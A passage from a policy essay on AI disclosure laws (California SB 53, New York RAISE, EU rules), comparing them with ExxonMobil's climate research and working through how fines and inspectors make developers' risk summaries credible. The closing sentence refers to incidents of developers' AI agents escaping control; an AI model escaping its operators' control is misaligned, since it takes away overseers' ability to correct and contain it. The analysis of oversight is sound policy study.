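The California Report uses case studies from consumer products and energy to argue that governments should draw on an industry's expertise but check its claims independently. Oil companies' climate research is a good test of what compulsory disclosure might reveal. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared projections that the company's scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. They judged 63 to 83 per cent of the projections accurate. Meanwhile, the company publicly emphasised the uncertainty of climate science.

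A law that forced Exxon to hand over its internal assessments in the 1980s would have embarrassed the company but taught climate scientists relatively little. Exxon's researchers published some of their work in journals, and university scientists, who could study the atmosphere without Exxon's permission, were reaching similar conclusions. The disclosure would mainly have revealed the gap between what the company's experts thought and what its executives told the public.

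Governments could probably learn more by requiring a developer to disclose documents about an unreleased AI model than the energy case suggests. The documents would reveal any similar gap at the developer, and they would also contain facts about the model that no university could find out independently.

The Exxon case also suggests a limit of disclosure laws, since a regulator that can only collect documents cannot get results from tests that were never run. Exxon's files were informative because the company had paid for good research. A developer that expects regulators to read its test results has a reason to run fewer tests, or easy ones. The EU and state laws partly prevent this by requiring developers to assess certain risks, but the developers still design most of the assessments.

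### Does compulsion weaken developers or help them?

Laws that require disclosure might reduce developers' authority, because officials who can get the facts don't need to take developers' word for them. They might also increase it, because developers would still write the reports, and a report filed under a statute looks more trustworthy than a blog post.

The second effect can be real. Suppose 100 developers each send a regulator a summary of the risks from their internal models. Twenty have a serious problem, and with no penalty for hiding it, all 20 do. Every summary is then reassuring, and the regulator should be 80 per cent confident in each one. If the threat of a fine makes ten of the 20 disclose their problem, 90 reassuring summaries remain, of which 80 are true, so her confidence in each should rise to about 89 per cent. If inspectors then expose eight of the ten developers still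 hiding a problem, it should rise to about 98 per cent.

In this example the honest developers gain credibility and deserve it, but it comes from the fines and the inspectors. Their control over access adds nothing, and Anthropic's veto over METR's reports had even made a favourable report less convincing. If developers' standing grows this way, the original argument is wrong about its source.

SB 53 and RAISE set low fines and provide no inspectors. If California has a one in ten chance of catching a false summary, a $1 million penalty costs a dishonest developer $100,000 on average, which is trivial compared with the cost of delaying a flagship model. A European fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover could cost a company with a €20 billion turnover €600 million, or €60 million on average at the same odds. Regulators in Brussels therefore have more reason than those in Sacramento to believe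 what developers send them, even before testing anything.

Officials may wrongly trust the California summaries as much as they would inspected reports. If the fines deterred nobody, an official who assumed that someone was checking the summaries would be 98 per cent confident when she should be 80 per cent confident. Control over access would then matter a great deal, because the developer would be submitting, on an official form, an account that the official still couldn't check.

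The evidence so far favours the second prediction for the state laws, because under them developers write the summaries and nobody independent checks them. The first prediction has more support where officials can demand the underlying records or examine the model. The Commission has that power but hasn't published any results from using it, and California is trying to get the records in court.

Even then, the public may not see what developers disclose, because SB 53 exempts both the quarterly summaries and the incident reports from public records requests. Californians who want to know how often a developer's agents escape control must rely on what the company publishes, unless an official chooses to reveal more, as Bonta did.
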